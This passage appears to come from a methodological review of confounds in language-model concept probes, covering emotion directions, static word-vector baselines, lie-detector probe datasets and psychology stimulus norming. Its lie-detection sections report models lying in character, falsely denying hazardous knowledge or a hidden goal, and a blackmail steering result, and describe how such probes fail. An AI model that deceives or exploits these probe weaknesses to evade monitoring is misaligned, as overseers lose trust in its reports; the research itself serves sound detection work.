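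Matching doesn't settle the question and can even make leftover vocabulary easier to detect. Suppose each word in an 80-word text has a random score with a standard deviation of 1, and eight words in the emotional version score 2 points higher than their counterparts in the neutral version. The average scores of the two versions then differ by 0.2, and a randomly chosen emotional text will outscore a randomly chosen neutral one about 90% of the time.

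If the two versions of a vignette share 60 of their 80 words, the random scores of those words cancel when the versions are compared. The emotional version then scores higher than the neutral one more than 99% of the time, because matching removes noise from the comparison but leaves the eight telltale words.

Keeman's closest equivalent to a static baseline is a probe at layer 0, which he describes as effectively a bag-of-words classifier, meaning it ignores word order. It gave his 24 vivid neutral texts an average probability of 0.32 of being emotional, compared with 0.04 at layer 10. He takes the drop as evidence that the model computes emotional meaning that can't be determined from the words alone.

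Using this as a baseline has two problems. The 0.32 describes only the 24 vivid neutral texts, and a baseline also needs scores for the vignettes and their neutral counterparts. It is also unclear which activations the probe used. Keeman says he took them at the colon after "Answer" in the prompt. Before any attention, the colon has the same embedding whatever text precedes it, so a probe applied there would give every text the same score. Since the scores varied, either the model had already done some processing or the activations came from somewhere else.

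VADER's AUC of 0.69 suggests that a trained baseline would do fairly well on *AIPsy-Affect*, since it could learn from words that VADER doesn't list. If a baseline trained on averaged static word vectors reached 0.95, near-perfect scores from language model probes would be weak evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. Keeman's interpretation would be much stronger if that baseline reached only 0.70.

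The test would take little work, because Keeman's texts are public and Barenholtz has released a script that runs the baseline on any labeled set. The test should hold out whole domains and keep both versions of each vignette on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe trained on the version with the father's rage might classify the neutral version as emotional because both mention the same brother and college fund, which would make the baseline look worse than it is.

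### Where language models do better

Barenholtz himself reports that language models outperform static word vectors on other tasks. Averaged word vectors explain 50% to 59% of the variance in the coordinates of places from around the world, while Llama-2-7B explains about 88%. Language models also separate descriptions of pain from control sentences more accurately. But he didn't run a language model on the 709 emotion stories, so the size of its advantage there is unknown.

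*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) compared a probe on Llama 3.2 3B with a classifier that used only weighted word counts. Both used the same 4,000 short descriptions of situations, written by people and labeled with one of ten emotions. On held-out texts, the probe identified 63.6% of the emotions and the word-count classifier identified 54.6%. Guessing would give 10%.

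The word counts therefore achieved 83% of the probe's margin over chance. Some of the descriptions name the feeling ("I was scared"), which helps both methods. The other nine points show that the model adds something, which could be an understanding of the situation or better knowledge of which words go together, since a language model learns from far more text than Bollepally and colleagues gave their classifier.

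Hollowell's averaged token embeddings from Gemma 2 suggest the same conclusion. The pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions in these embeddings correlated at 0.88 with the pattern at layer 31.

A critic could also object that static vectors themselves record meaning. The vector for "urn" is close to the vector for "funeral" because people write about both when someone dies, and a human reader of Keeman's vignette relies on the urn too. On this view, a good baseline score means that emotional meaning is easy to find in words, and it doesn't count against the language model. This is a fair point about what the baseline measures. But Barenholtz argues that we can't use a high decoding score to distinguish an emotion concept from fixed word associations, since both would produce it. He doesn't claim that language models lack emotion concepts.

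If averaged static word vectors match a probe's accuracy, that accuracy is not evidence that the model has combined the words into an understanding of the situation, though it may have done so. If the probe does better, the model has extracted something that the averages lack, which may or may not be the emotion. Barenholtz recommends reporting both the size and the kind of advantage. For emotions, it would be useful to test whether the model gains mostly on stories about unusual events, where the typical vocabulary is missing.

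Anthropic's Tylenol test gets around the baseline almost entirely, because only the dose changes. Hong reports a similar effect of changing numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test such scenarios. They do make one clear prediction, though. Replacing "1000" with "8000" in a message of *n* words changes its score by

*d*·(*w*₈₀₀₀ − *w*₁₀₀₀)/*n*

and nothing in this expression depends on the other words. The change would be the same in an equally long message about walking 1,000 or 8,000 steps. If a model's "afraid" direction responds to the dose but not to the steps, fixed word scores can't explain it.

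Averaged word vectors also can't be used to test steering, since they don't generate text or make decisions. The baseline therefore can't test Anthropic's blackmail results, but the confound still applies to the steering direction. To attribute the effect to desperation, researchers would have to compare it with the effect of steering toward the vocabulary of debt, eviction and job loss without the feeling.

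One way to make that comparison is to split the activations. For place names, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from the static vectors to the language model's activations, then subtracted the part the map predicted. This removed a third or less of the variation in the activations, but the share of variance in latitude that a Llama-2 probe could explain fell from 88% to between 27% and 39%. For emotions, the predicted part could serve as a vocabulary direction and the rest as a direction with less vocabulary in it. Subtracting the predicted part would probably remove some of the emotion too, because words predict emotions.

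Writing pairs of texts that use the same words avoids that loss. One example is "The crash killed her son but spared the dog" and "The crash killed the dog but spared her son". Both sentences contain exactly the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical, but only one describes the death of a child. A direction for grief should separate them clearly. Such pairs are hard to write at the length of a story, and a set of them would cover only a narrow range of situations. But even a few hundred could be used to test directions extracted from ordinary stories.

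## Fiction and role-play in datasets for lie detection

Two texts can share a topic, a length and most of their words and still be different kinds of text. For example, the speaker may be a fictional character in one and a chat model's usual assistant in the other. Researchers who build lie detectors have studied this confound more closely than those who work on emotion.

Lie-detection probes score whether a model is stating something it believes to be false. Training one requires examples of lies, but chat models seldom lie unprompted. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected lies from deception games, from instructions and pressure to lie, and from conversations in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably. Honest examples need no such setup, so if most of the false statements in a training set come from characters or follow an instruction to deceive,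 a probe can score well by recognizing the character or the instruction.

In 2024, Levy tested a lie probe in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* and found that it responded to both lies and harmless fiction writing. Levy suggested that the probe detected anything other than factual recall. Extra training data made the probe more specific, but the improvement did not carry over to other domains.

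### False answers from characters

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three chat models answer yes-or-no questions in the role of 15 characters who reject the facts, including a flat-earther, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. Each model also answered the same questions as an ordinary assistant. The final dataset has 1,486 questions, each with one true and one false answer from every model, for a total of 8,916 answers.

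In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so every false answer came after a prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" and every true answer came after the assistant prompt. A probe could therefore get a perfect score from the prompt alone. The researchers then put both answers after the character prompt.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new probe of their own. The table gives the probes' AUCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. It also shows whether the prompts in each probe's training set revealed which examples were lies.

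| Training examples | Prompt reveals the label | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements without a chat format | No | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same kind of statements as assistant replies | No | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies in the same conversation | No | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | Yes | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
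| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | Yes | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to be truthful or to deceive | Yes | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers given honestly or deceptively on instruction, then "Did you lie?" | Yes | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | No | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no | No | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
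| The new training set | No | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two probes built from a single question did poorly from the start. Among the other earlier probes, those whose training prompts revealed the label lost between 0.10 and 0.57 when both answers followed the character prompt, while the rest lost about 0.02 at most. The two Gemma models show much the same pattern. The one clear exception is the probe trained on plain statements as assistant replies, which fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4.

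The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt and 0.328 when the same answers followed the character prompt. The probe was apparently sensitive to whether an answer suited its prompt.

Holding the prompt constant doesn't remove every confound. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". The probe trained on true and false replies in the same conversation had worked well on the characters, but in this test it almost always ranked the wrong answer as more truthful. This may be because its training replies either repeated or contradicted the system prompt, so the true replies were also the ones that agreed with it.

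Von Klinski and colleagues ran two more tests of this kind. In the first, earlier turns of a game reward wrong answers until the model expects to give another wrong answer. This tests for likelihood as a confound, which is plausible because models usually assign higher probability to true statements. In the original character dataset, the true answer was more likely in 83% of pairs. In the second test, the model plays someone who privately believes a false sum but isn't instructed to say so. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests in Llama. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, so other confounds probably remain.

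### Training examples that break the pattern

The new training set covers the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the symbols of chemical elements. A third of it consists of plain statements, and another third of negated ones. In the rest, the system prompt tells the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly. The set includes both answers, labeled by whether they are true, so the answer labeled false is the one that follows the instruction. All three models assign that answer over 99% of the probability.

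This reduces the confound but doesn't remove it. If a false reply to "Please state a fact" counts as disobedience, then two thirds of the true examples are obedient, compared with one third of the false ones, so the imbalance falls from 1 to 1/3. With a truth effect of size 1 and an obedience effect of size 2, a difference of means would have a cosine of 0.83 with the truth direction, up from 0.45. The researchers instead trained a logistic regression, which can use the examples that break the pattern to reduce the remaining confound.

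Part of the improvement came from changing where the activation was read, not from the composition of the set. Moving the reading from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the assistant's turn had already raised the score with the same character prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding the forced wrong answers to the chat-format version raised that score from 0.885 to 0.975, and its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

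The perfect compliance score is weak evidence because the training examples contain nearly the same conflict as the test. The character scores are more convincing, and the new probe averaged at least 0.900 in all three models. Its lowest score always came from a fictional character. When both answers followed the character prompt, it scored 0.892 on the wizard in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contains so much about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

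### What an instruction pair captures

A popular way to train a lie probe is to use the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. Both copies have the same topic, vocabulary and length, so any difference in their activations must come from the instruction.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the set of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They used dozens of instruction pairs covering many kinds of deception, while the sets of facts differed mainly in subject and sentence structure.

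They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the result would look the same if the probes detected any other property that differs between the instructions, such as the kind of character the model is playing. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) uses the standard pair of instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. Both instructions involve pretending, so its effect cancels out, but they still differ in the type of character.

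Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe from this pair flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one role-play scenario, the model acted as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. When it truthfully admitted that Boeing had known about software problems, the probe scored the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies classified this answer correctly.

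On a test set of lies told under pressure about known facts, the standard pair had an AUC of 0.374 and the best specialized pair had 0.697. The researchers chose that pair using the test results, which biases its score upward, but the choice was fairly stable. When they split each test set in half, the best pair on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance.

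Whether role-play counts as a confound depends on what the detector is for. Von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag false claims a model makes while playing a flat-earther, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Natarajan and colleagues expect AI companies to prefer a probe that ignores harmless role-play. Either way, the training set needs both true and false statements inside and outside role-play, because otherwise the probe can't be trained to distinguish falsehood from role-play.

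### More kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or a mixture of all three, and tested them on four other sets of lies. The best type of training lie varied with the test set and the layer, and the mixture was never the best. They used few examples and did no significance tests, so the exact ranking means little. But the mixture's poor results suggest that collecting a wider variety of lies is not enough to solve the problem if every type of lie has the same confound.

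In one test set, models falsely deny knowing how to do something hazardous. A standard linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.14 or 0.13 there, depending on the layer, so it usually ranked the false denials as more honest than the truthful answers. A probe trained on half of that set reached about 0.95 on the other half, which shows that the activations contain the information needed to tell them apart. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. Compliance is another possible explanation, because safety training encourages models to deny hazardous knowledge.

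Using lies that models write themselves doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained detectors on such lies in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), and the detectors barely beat simple prompting in new settings. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to lie without instructions, but then its statements may be wrongly labeled as lies, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it. Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of such models in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting.

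In research on human deception, *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) notes that people hired to write fake reviews are trying to write deceptive text, not to deceive anyone. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) used a cleaner design. It gave every participant the same kind of task, such as arguing that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and labeled a text deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim. The deceptive and honest writers therefore had the same instruction and genre.

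Hollinsworth and colleagues used a comparable design for language models. In 76% of their 163,016 conversations, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" after an answer that may be true or false. The reply "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, and "No" is the reverse. The set includes all four combinations, so neither the earlier answer nor the reply determines the label by itself. A difference of means would cancel any fixed effect of either one.

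They then tested a probe on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. The probe distinguished the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 0.995. The visible framing can't explain this result because the conversations had the same structure. The probe was a small transformer that read many layers and tokens, so a single direction might not do as well.

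### Emotion directions in other formats

No published study appears to run an equivalent of the character test for emotion, which would compare directions for the same emotions extracted from matched fiction and non-fiction. Evidence on other changes of format is limited.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions they extracted from stories agreed fairly well with directions for the current speaker's emotion in dialogue. But directions for the other speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the current speaker's. Researchers who read a fear direction from stories while the assistant is speaking could therefore miss the user's fear.

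Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the frame of their stories, presenting them as something the assistant was telling a user, and the emotion directions came out almost the same. The frame was the same for every emotion, so it canceled in the subtraction. This is consistent with the results on lies, because in many lie datasets the frame differs between the true and false examples and so does not cancel.

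*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of first and third person, using short sentences about pain written in both. The directions from the two versions had cosines of 0.73, 0.67 and 0.63 in three models. The first-person direction separated third-person pain from control sentences with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97, but relative to the controls, third-person pain scored only about half as high as first-person pain. A monitor with a cutoff chosen on first-person sentences could therefore miss many third-person pain sentences despite the high AUCs.

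In Xing and colleagues' experiment, directions for the same emotion had average cosines of 0.60 to 0.71 when only the story writer changed. The cosines between directions from stories and directions from images were only 0.15 to 0.31. The cosine of about 0.7 between first-person and third-person directions therefore suggests that switching person changes a direction about as much as switching writers, though the models and concepts were different.

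Suppose two equally long directions are each the sum of one shared part and one unique part, with all three parts perpendicular. Each direction's cosine with the shared part is then the square root of the cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 0.67 between them corresponds to 0.82 with the shared part, and 0.25 corresponds to 0.50. Even the lower figure can be enough for steering, since Xing and colleagues found that story directions changed how models interpreted faces about as effectively as image directions did.

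The shared part may contain a confound. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports that about a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions in a speech model came from using the same speakers. When each half of the data had different speakers, the "angry" directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, barely above the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprised". Ferrara's paired sentences describe the same events in both grammatical persons, which probably raises the cosines between the resulting directions in a similar way.

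Research on emotion recognition is another reason to be cautious about first-person reports. According to *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026), models trained on observers' labels were worse at predicting the emotions people reported in themselves, and self-reported arousal remained largely unpredictable. A story told by an outside narrator also gives an observer's view.

Hollowell limits his conclusions to emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction", but other researchers have already used directions extracted from stories outside fiction. Vetticaden and colleagues, for example, applied directions from 2,875 stories written by Claude to their simulated witnesses, who answer questions in the first person.

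### Concepts that belong to a genre

Some concepts are hard to separate from a genre because they seldom occur outside it. Terror, for example, is much more common in novels than in tax guides. Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts about terror, 950 of them fiction, and 1,000 comparison texts, 200 of them fiction. Making both groups half fiction would require discarding 900 of the terror texts, because only 50 are non-fiction. Making the comparison texts 95% fiction, like the terror texts, would keep all 1,000 terror texts but only about 210 comparison texts.

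Either method removes the genre term from the subtraction, but the second produces a direction based almost entirely on terror in fiction. If *c*₁ is the effect of terror on activations in fiction and *c*₂ is its effect in non-fiction, the direction is 0.95*c*₁ + 0.05*c*₂. If the two effects differ, the direction can work badly on non-fiction even when genre is no longer a confound. Subtracting a grand mean over many emotions is more demanding because every emotion then needs the same mix of genres.

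A writer model can easily generate the missing combinations, but the text may not be natural. For example, it can produce a terrified tax guide, but may turn it into a parody or a story about an accountant. For lies, the rare combination is an ordinary assistant stating something it believes to be false with no character, game or instruction behind it. Researchers who prompt a model for such lies reintroduce an instruction to lie, which is part of the framing they wanted to remove.

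Genre also involves several properties, so two sets of stories can both be fiction and still differ. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) reports that genre novels contain slightly more events than literary novels and take a slightly more circuitous path through their material. If terror stories have more events than stories about contentment, a researcher who has balanced the label "fiction" still has to balance the number of events, and a terrifying story in which little happens is harder to write.

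## How psychologists rate and match emotional stimuli

To match two sets of stories on arousal, a researcher first has to measure how arousing the stories are. Psychologists have long had the same problem with pictures and words. They handle it by norming, in which a sample of people rates every candidate stimulus on fixed scales before the experiment. They then use the average ratings, called norms, to choose stimuli.

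### Pictures and words with published ratings

The International Affective Picture System (IAPS) is a standard set of pictures. Its norms cover 956 pictures, each rated by about 100 college students (Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2013, *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*). The students used the Self-Assessment Manikin, a pair of nine-point scales with cartoon figures illustrating the steps from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused.

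For words, most experimenters long relied on the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Bradley and Lang published in 1999. It contains ratings of 1,034 words for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel). Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, extended the method to most well-known English words. They recruited 1,827 people online to rate lists of about 350 words, each on a single dimension. Every list began with ten words that spanned the scale, such as from "statue" to "sex" for arousal, to show raters what range to expect.

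The NRC lexicon, named after Canada's National Research Council, is larger still. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) introduced the first version, which used best-worst scaling, where raters see a few words at a time and pick the highest and the lowest. For the terms added in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), raters scored one term at a time on a seven-point scale.

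| | Warriner and colleagues | NRC lexicon, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 13,915 words | 55,001 words and phrases |
| What raters reported | How they felt while reading the word | What most English speakers would agree on |
| Ratings per term | Mostly 18 to 30 | About 8 |
| Reliability, valence | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Reliability, arousal | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Reliability, dominance | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The reliabilities are split-half correlations. The researchers divide the raters of each word into two random groups, average each group's ratings, and correlate the two sets of averages.

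The NRC averages, from eight ratings per word, were more consistent than Warriner and colleagues' averages from twenty, probably in large part because the two studies asked different questions. People can agree that "murderer" is an agitating word even if reading it leaves some of them calm. Mohammad also improved consistency by discarding everyone who gave the expected answer to fewer than 80% of the control questions, which removes careless raters but also some who honestly disagree. High reliability therefore doesn't make the NRC ratings better for every purpose. A researcher who wants to know how a text makes readers feel needs the question that Warriner and colleagues asked, even though the answers are noisier.

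Noise in the norms also limits how well any concept direction's scores can correlate with them. The expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. For Warriner and colleagues' arousal norms, this ceiling is between 0.83 and 0.90, depending on whether the published reliability already corrects for splitting the raters in half. For valence, it is at least 0.96. Noisier arousal ratings could therefore explain some of the gap between valence and arousal in tests of language models.

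### Selecting matched items

With norms, an experimenter can pick words that differ in valence but have similar arousal, frequency and length. Warriner and colleagues found that more pleasant words tend to be more common, easier to picture and learned earlier in childhood, so two lists chosen for valence alone would probably differ in all three.

*Item-Wise and Distribution-Wise Matching* (2020), a guide to choosing stimuli with software, contrasts two ways of matching. Item-wise matching pairs each item with a similar one in the other condition. In the guide's example, the program finds 50 pairs of male and female faces that differ by at most one year in age and half a unit in width. Distribution-wise matching only requires the two groups to have similar ages and widths overall.

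Keeman's vignettes are matched item by item with neutral versions, which Keeman wrote instead of searching for existing matches. A difference of means doesn't require item-by-item matching. If each extra point of arousal shifts the activations by the same amount, the two sets only need equal average arousal. If very high arousal has a disproportionate effect, their arousal distributions have to match as well.

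### The V-shaped relation between valence and arousal

Ideally, a stimulus set would contain every combination of valence and arousal in equal numbers. But very pleasant and very unpleasant things tend to be more arousing than neutral ones, so a plot of arousal against valence is roughly V-shaped and some combinations are hard to find.

Kuppens and colleagues tested this in eight data sets, comparing a V with a straight line, no relation and several other shapes:

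| Material | Best simple description | Variance in arousal explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings of 956 IAPS pictures | V | 34% |
| Individual people's ratings of IAPS pictures | V | 18% |
| 16 IAPS pictures chosen to cover all combinations | Slightly rising line | 9% |
| A remembered emotion | V | 8% |
| Current feelings | V | 6% |
| Nine abstract or modern paintings | V | 3% |
| Feelings in daily life (two studies) | V | 1% in each |

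The V-shaped relation between valence and arousal is strongest in the picture norms and nearly vanishes in daily life. Kuppens and colleagues point out that the picture set may be partly responsible. A set with many mutilated bodies and erotic scenes, but few pictures that are arousing and neutral in valence, would produce a V even if valence and arousal were unrelated in people's minds. When researchers chose 16 pictures to cover the whole range of valence and arousal combinations evenly, the V disappeared.

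The same doubt applies to findings about language models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* reports that emotions form a V in the activations of Gemma 2 and Mistral, with neutral text at its point. The texts were Reddit comments, which may express calm despair less often than angry despair.

The relation between valence and arousal also varies greatly from person to person. Among individuals who rated many pictures or reported their feelings many times, Kuppens and colleagues found almost every possible relation, including arousal rising with valence and arousal falling with it. In a comparison of five places, the V-shaped relation was steepest in Canada and Spain, shallower in Japan and Korea, and almost flat in Hong Kong. Two sets of stories that American raters judge equally arousing may therefore not be equally arousing to readers elsewhere.

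Even the distinction between valence and arousal depends partly on the rating scales. In *How Are You Feeling?* (2013), people rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings on two separate scales instead of a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant. The sum of the two ratings was equivalent to the arousal they reported. *Are Valence and Arousal Separable in Emotional Experience* (2015) notes that researchers who use IAPS norms to sort stimuli into conditions assume the two-dimensional model, so their conclusions depend on it.

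An experimenter who accepts the model still has to counteract the V-shaped relation between valence and arousal when matching pictures on arousal. In the IAPS norms, arousal rises by about 0.79 points for each point of unpleasantness, so a picture three points below neutral is on average about 2.4 points more arousing than a neutral one. The experimenter might close this gap by choosing unpleasant pictures that are 1.2 points less arousing than is typical for their valence, and neutral ones that are 1.2 points more arousing.

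Such items tend to be unusual partly by chance. Suppose the arousal ratings have a reliability of 0.7 and valence explains a third of their variance. Noise then accounts for 30% of the total variance and real differences unrelated to valence for 37%, so only about 55% (37/67) of an item's deviation from the V is likely to reappear when new people rate it. The deviations of 1.2 points would shrink to about 0.66, and two groups that looked perfectly matched would differ by about 1.1 points. Averaging over 100 raters, as in the IAPS, greatly reduces this problem. With noisier norms, the experimenter should have new people rate the chosen items.

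### Do people remember emotional words because the words are related?

People usually remember emotional words better than neutral ones. Emotion may strengthen memory, but relatedness could also explain the difference, because "torture" and "misery" are more closely related than two neutral words picked at random, and people recall related words more easily. For years, experimenters controlled arousal and valence but not how closely the words in a list were related.

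In 2004, Talmi and Moscovitch tested whether this confound explained the effect. They compared lists of unpleasant, arousing words with lists of unrelated neutral words and lists of neutral words from a single category, such as kitchens or music. They used published norms to match the lists for familiarity, frequency, length and how easy the words were to picture. No norms existed for relatedness, so they had small groups of people rate every pair of words within a list from 1 to 7, which meant 378 pairs for a list of 28 words.

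In the first experiment, 60 students read a list aloud, one word every four seconds, in what they believed was a test of attention. After 40 to 45 minutes of other tasks, they wrote down every word they could remember. They recalled the emotional words better than the unrelated neutral ones, as in earlier studies, but they recalled the kitchen and music words as well as the emotional ones.

A separate group rated the kitchen and music words as slightly more arousing than the unrelated neutral words (about 1.6 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6), so their advantage in recall could have come from emotion. Talmi and Moscovitch repeated the experiment with words about driving, which were no more arousing than the unrelated words, and got the same result. When they analyzed recall word by word, relatedness predicted which words people remembered, but arousal did not.

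A null result from about 18 people per list is weak evidence by itself. But in another version, where people rated each word's familiarity, they recalled the driving words significantly better than the emotional ones. The last experiment mixed all three kinds of word in one list, in case emotional words are recalled better when they stand out among neutral ones. Emotional words again had no advantage over related neutral words.

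The relatedness confound accounted for the whole advantage of emotional items only when the stimuli were mild. Talmi and McGarry summarize later studies that used taboo words or pictures, which are more arousing. In those studies, controlling for relatedness reduced the advantage but did not remove it.

Concept directions can have the same confound. Averaging activations over many unrelated neutral texts cancels most of what the texts are about, while averaging over related texts preserves their shared theme. If the desperate stories resemble each other and the comparison texts are unrelated, subtracting the averages yields a direction that contains the stories' shared theme and almost no theme from the comparison texts. Talmi and Moscovitch's remedy would work here too. A researcher could extract a direction from neutral stories that are as similar to each other as the desperate ones, such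 as stories about driving, and check whether it does as well as the emotion direction on tests that are supposed to require emotion.

Talmi and Moscovitch's matching also shows the limits of published norms. In their last experiment, they used the norms to match the three groups of words for familiarity, but the participants' own familiarity ratings still differed slightly between the groups. They had to check that this difference had not produced the result.

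### Stimuli as a sample

The related neutral words came from only three categories, kitchens, music and driving, which may happen to be memorable. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark raised this kind of objection to language research in general. Experimenters treated their participants as a sample from a larger population, but didn't treat their words that way. Their significant results therefore applied only to the words they had tested, though they drew conclusions about language as a whole.

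Suppose words differ in how easy they are to remember, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and an experimenter draws two lists of ten words from the same pool. The average difficulty of the two lists will typically differ by 15 × √(2/10), or 6.7 points. Testing more people gives a more precise measurement of this gap but doesn't shrink it, so with enough participants the difference between two arbitrary lists becomes statistically significant.

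In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), Wells and Windschitl argue that using one stimulus per category creates a confound, which is a more basic problem than limited generalizability. If one man and one woman represent their genders in an experiment, any other difference between them is confounded with gender. Wells and Windschitl describe such an experiment as having a sample of one, however many participants take part.

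One of their examples is the credibility of child witnesses. Some studies had found that jurors believe children less than adults, some more, and some equally. Nearly all had used one child and one adult reading the same script. When Wells, Turtle and Luus filmed 42 witnesses, 14 in each of three age groups, credibility varied much more within each group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier results had therefore depended mostly on which child and which adult the researchers picked.

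A concept direction computed from one pair of prompts, as in the original version of activation addition, has the same weakness. Using a single model to write all the text is a milder case. Wells and Windschitl exempt stimuli that are the same in every condition, but that exemption covers only patterns that appear in the model's writing about every emotion, not those specific to one emotion, such as fear.

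Methodologists have mostly responded by recommending more stimuli and better statistics. In 2012, Judd, Westfall and Kenny argued for mixed models, which treat both participants and stimuli as random samples. Simonsohn (2025) objects in *Stimulus Plots* that this concern with generalizing to other stimuli has distracted researchers from the more basic question of whether the chosen stimuli have their effect for the hypothesized reason. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis propose choosing stimuli by a systematic, documented procedure and then plotting the result for each stimulus separately. Simonsohn thinks five to ten well-chosen stimuli can be enough.

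One of the reanalyses was of a study with 20 pairs of short scenarios, which had concluded that people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if the misdeed was intentional. This was true on average, but nearly half of the pairs didn't show the effect. It was largest for a pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose because of emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal that secret to get the man help, not to punish him.

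Large samples of synthetic text are easy to generate, so Simonsohn's concern is the more pressing one for concept directions. A plot with one point per topic could show that a "desperate" direction responds strongly to the stories about money and hardly at all to the rest.

### How many independent stories a corpus contains

The effective sample size of a large set of synthetic stories is also smaller than the number of stories. Two stories of desperation about the same pawn shop probably have more in common than two about different topics, so the correction used earlier for stories from the same reply also applies to stories on the same topic.

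Let *σ*² be the variance of some feature across stories, *m* the number of stories per topic, and *r* the correlation between two stories on the same topic. The average of one topic's *m* stories has a variance of *σ*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*. Averaging over all the topics, with *n* stories in total, gives

variance of the mean = *σ*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*n*

Independent stories would give *σ*²/*n*, so the corpus is worth *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) of them. At *r* = 0.5, Anthropic's design, in the first row, does much worse than designs with more topics:

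| Topics | Stories per topic | Total stories | Independent stories they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 185 |
| 100 | 120 | 12,000 | 198 |
| 300 | 4 | 1,200 | 480 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Writing ten times as many stories on the same topics adds almost nothing, because the effective number of independent texts can never exceed the number of topics divided by *r*, or 200 here. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions and balanced topics, reducing the number of independent texts per group from 1,200 to 185 would lower the cosine with the true concept from 0.74 to 0.40.

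The 0.5 is only an illustration. The relevant correlation may well be lower, because subtracting the grand mean cancels whatever a topic contributes to every emotion's stories. The remaining correlation reflects how similar stories with the same topic and emotion are, beyond what the topic and the emotion each explain. Anyone with a full corpus can estimate it by comparing the variance within these groups of 12 with the variance between them.

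Paraphrases are an extreme case of correlated stimuli. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) extracts a valence direction from nine stories, one for each of nine emotions, with 50 paraphrases of each. If paraphrases of one story correlate at 0.9, the 50 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent stories. The direction still agreed closely with human valence data in seven of 14 models (correlations above 0.85). That is plausible because all nine stories contribute to the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant, whereas a direction for one emotion would depend on a single plot.

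### From word norms to whole texts

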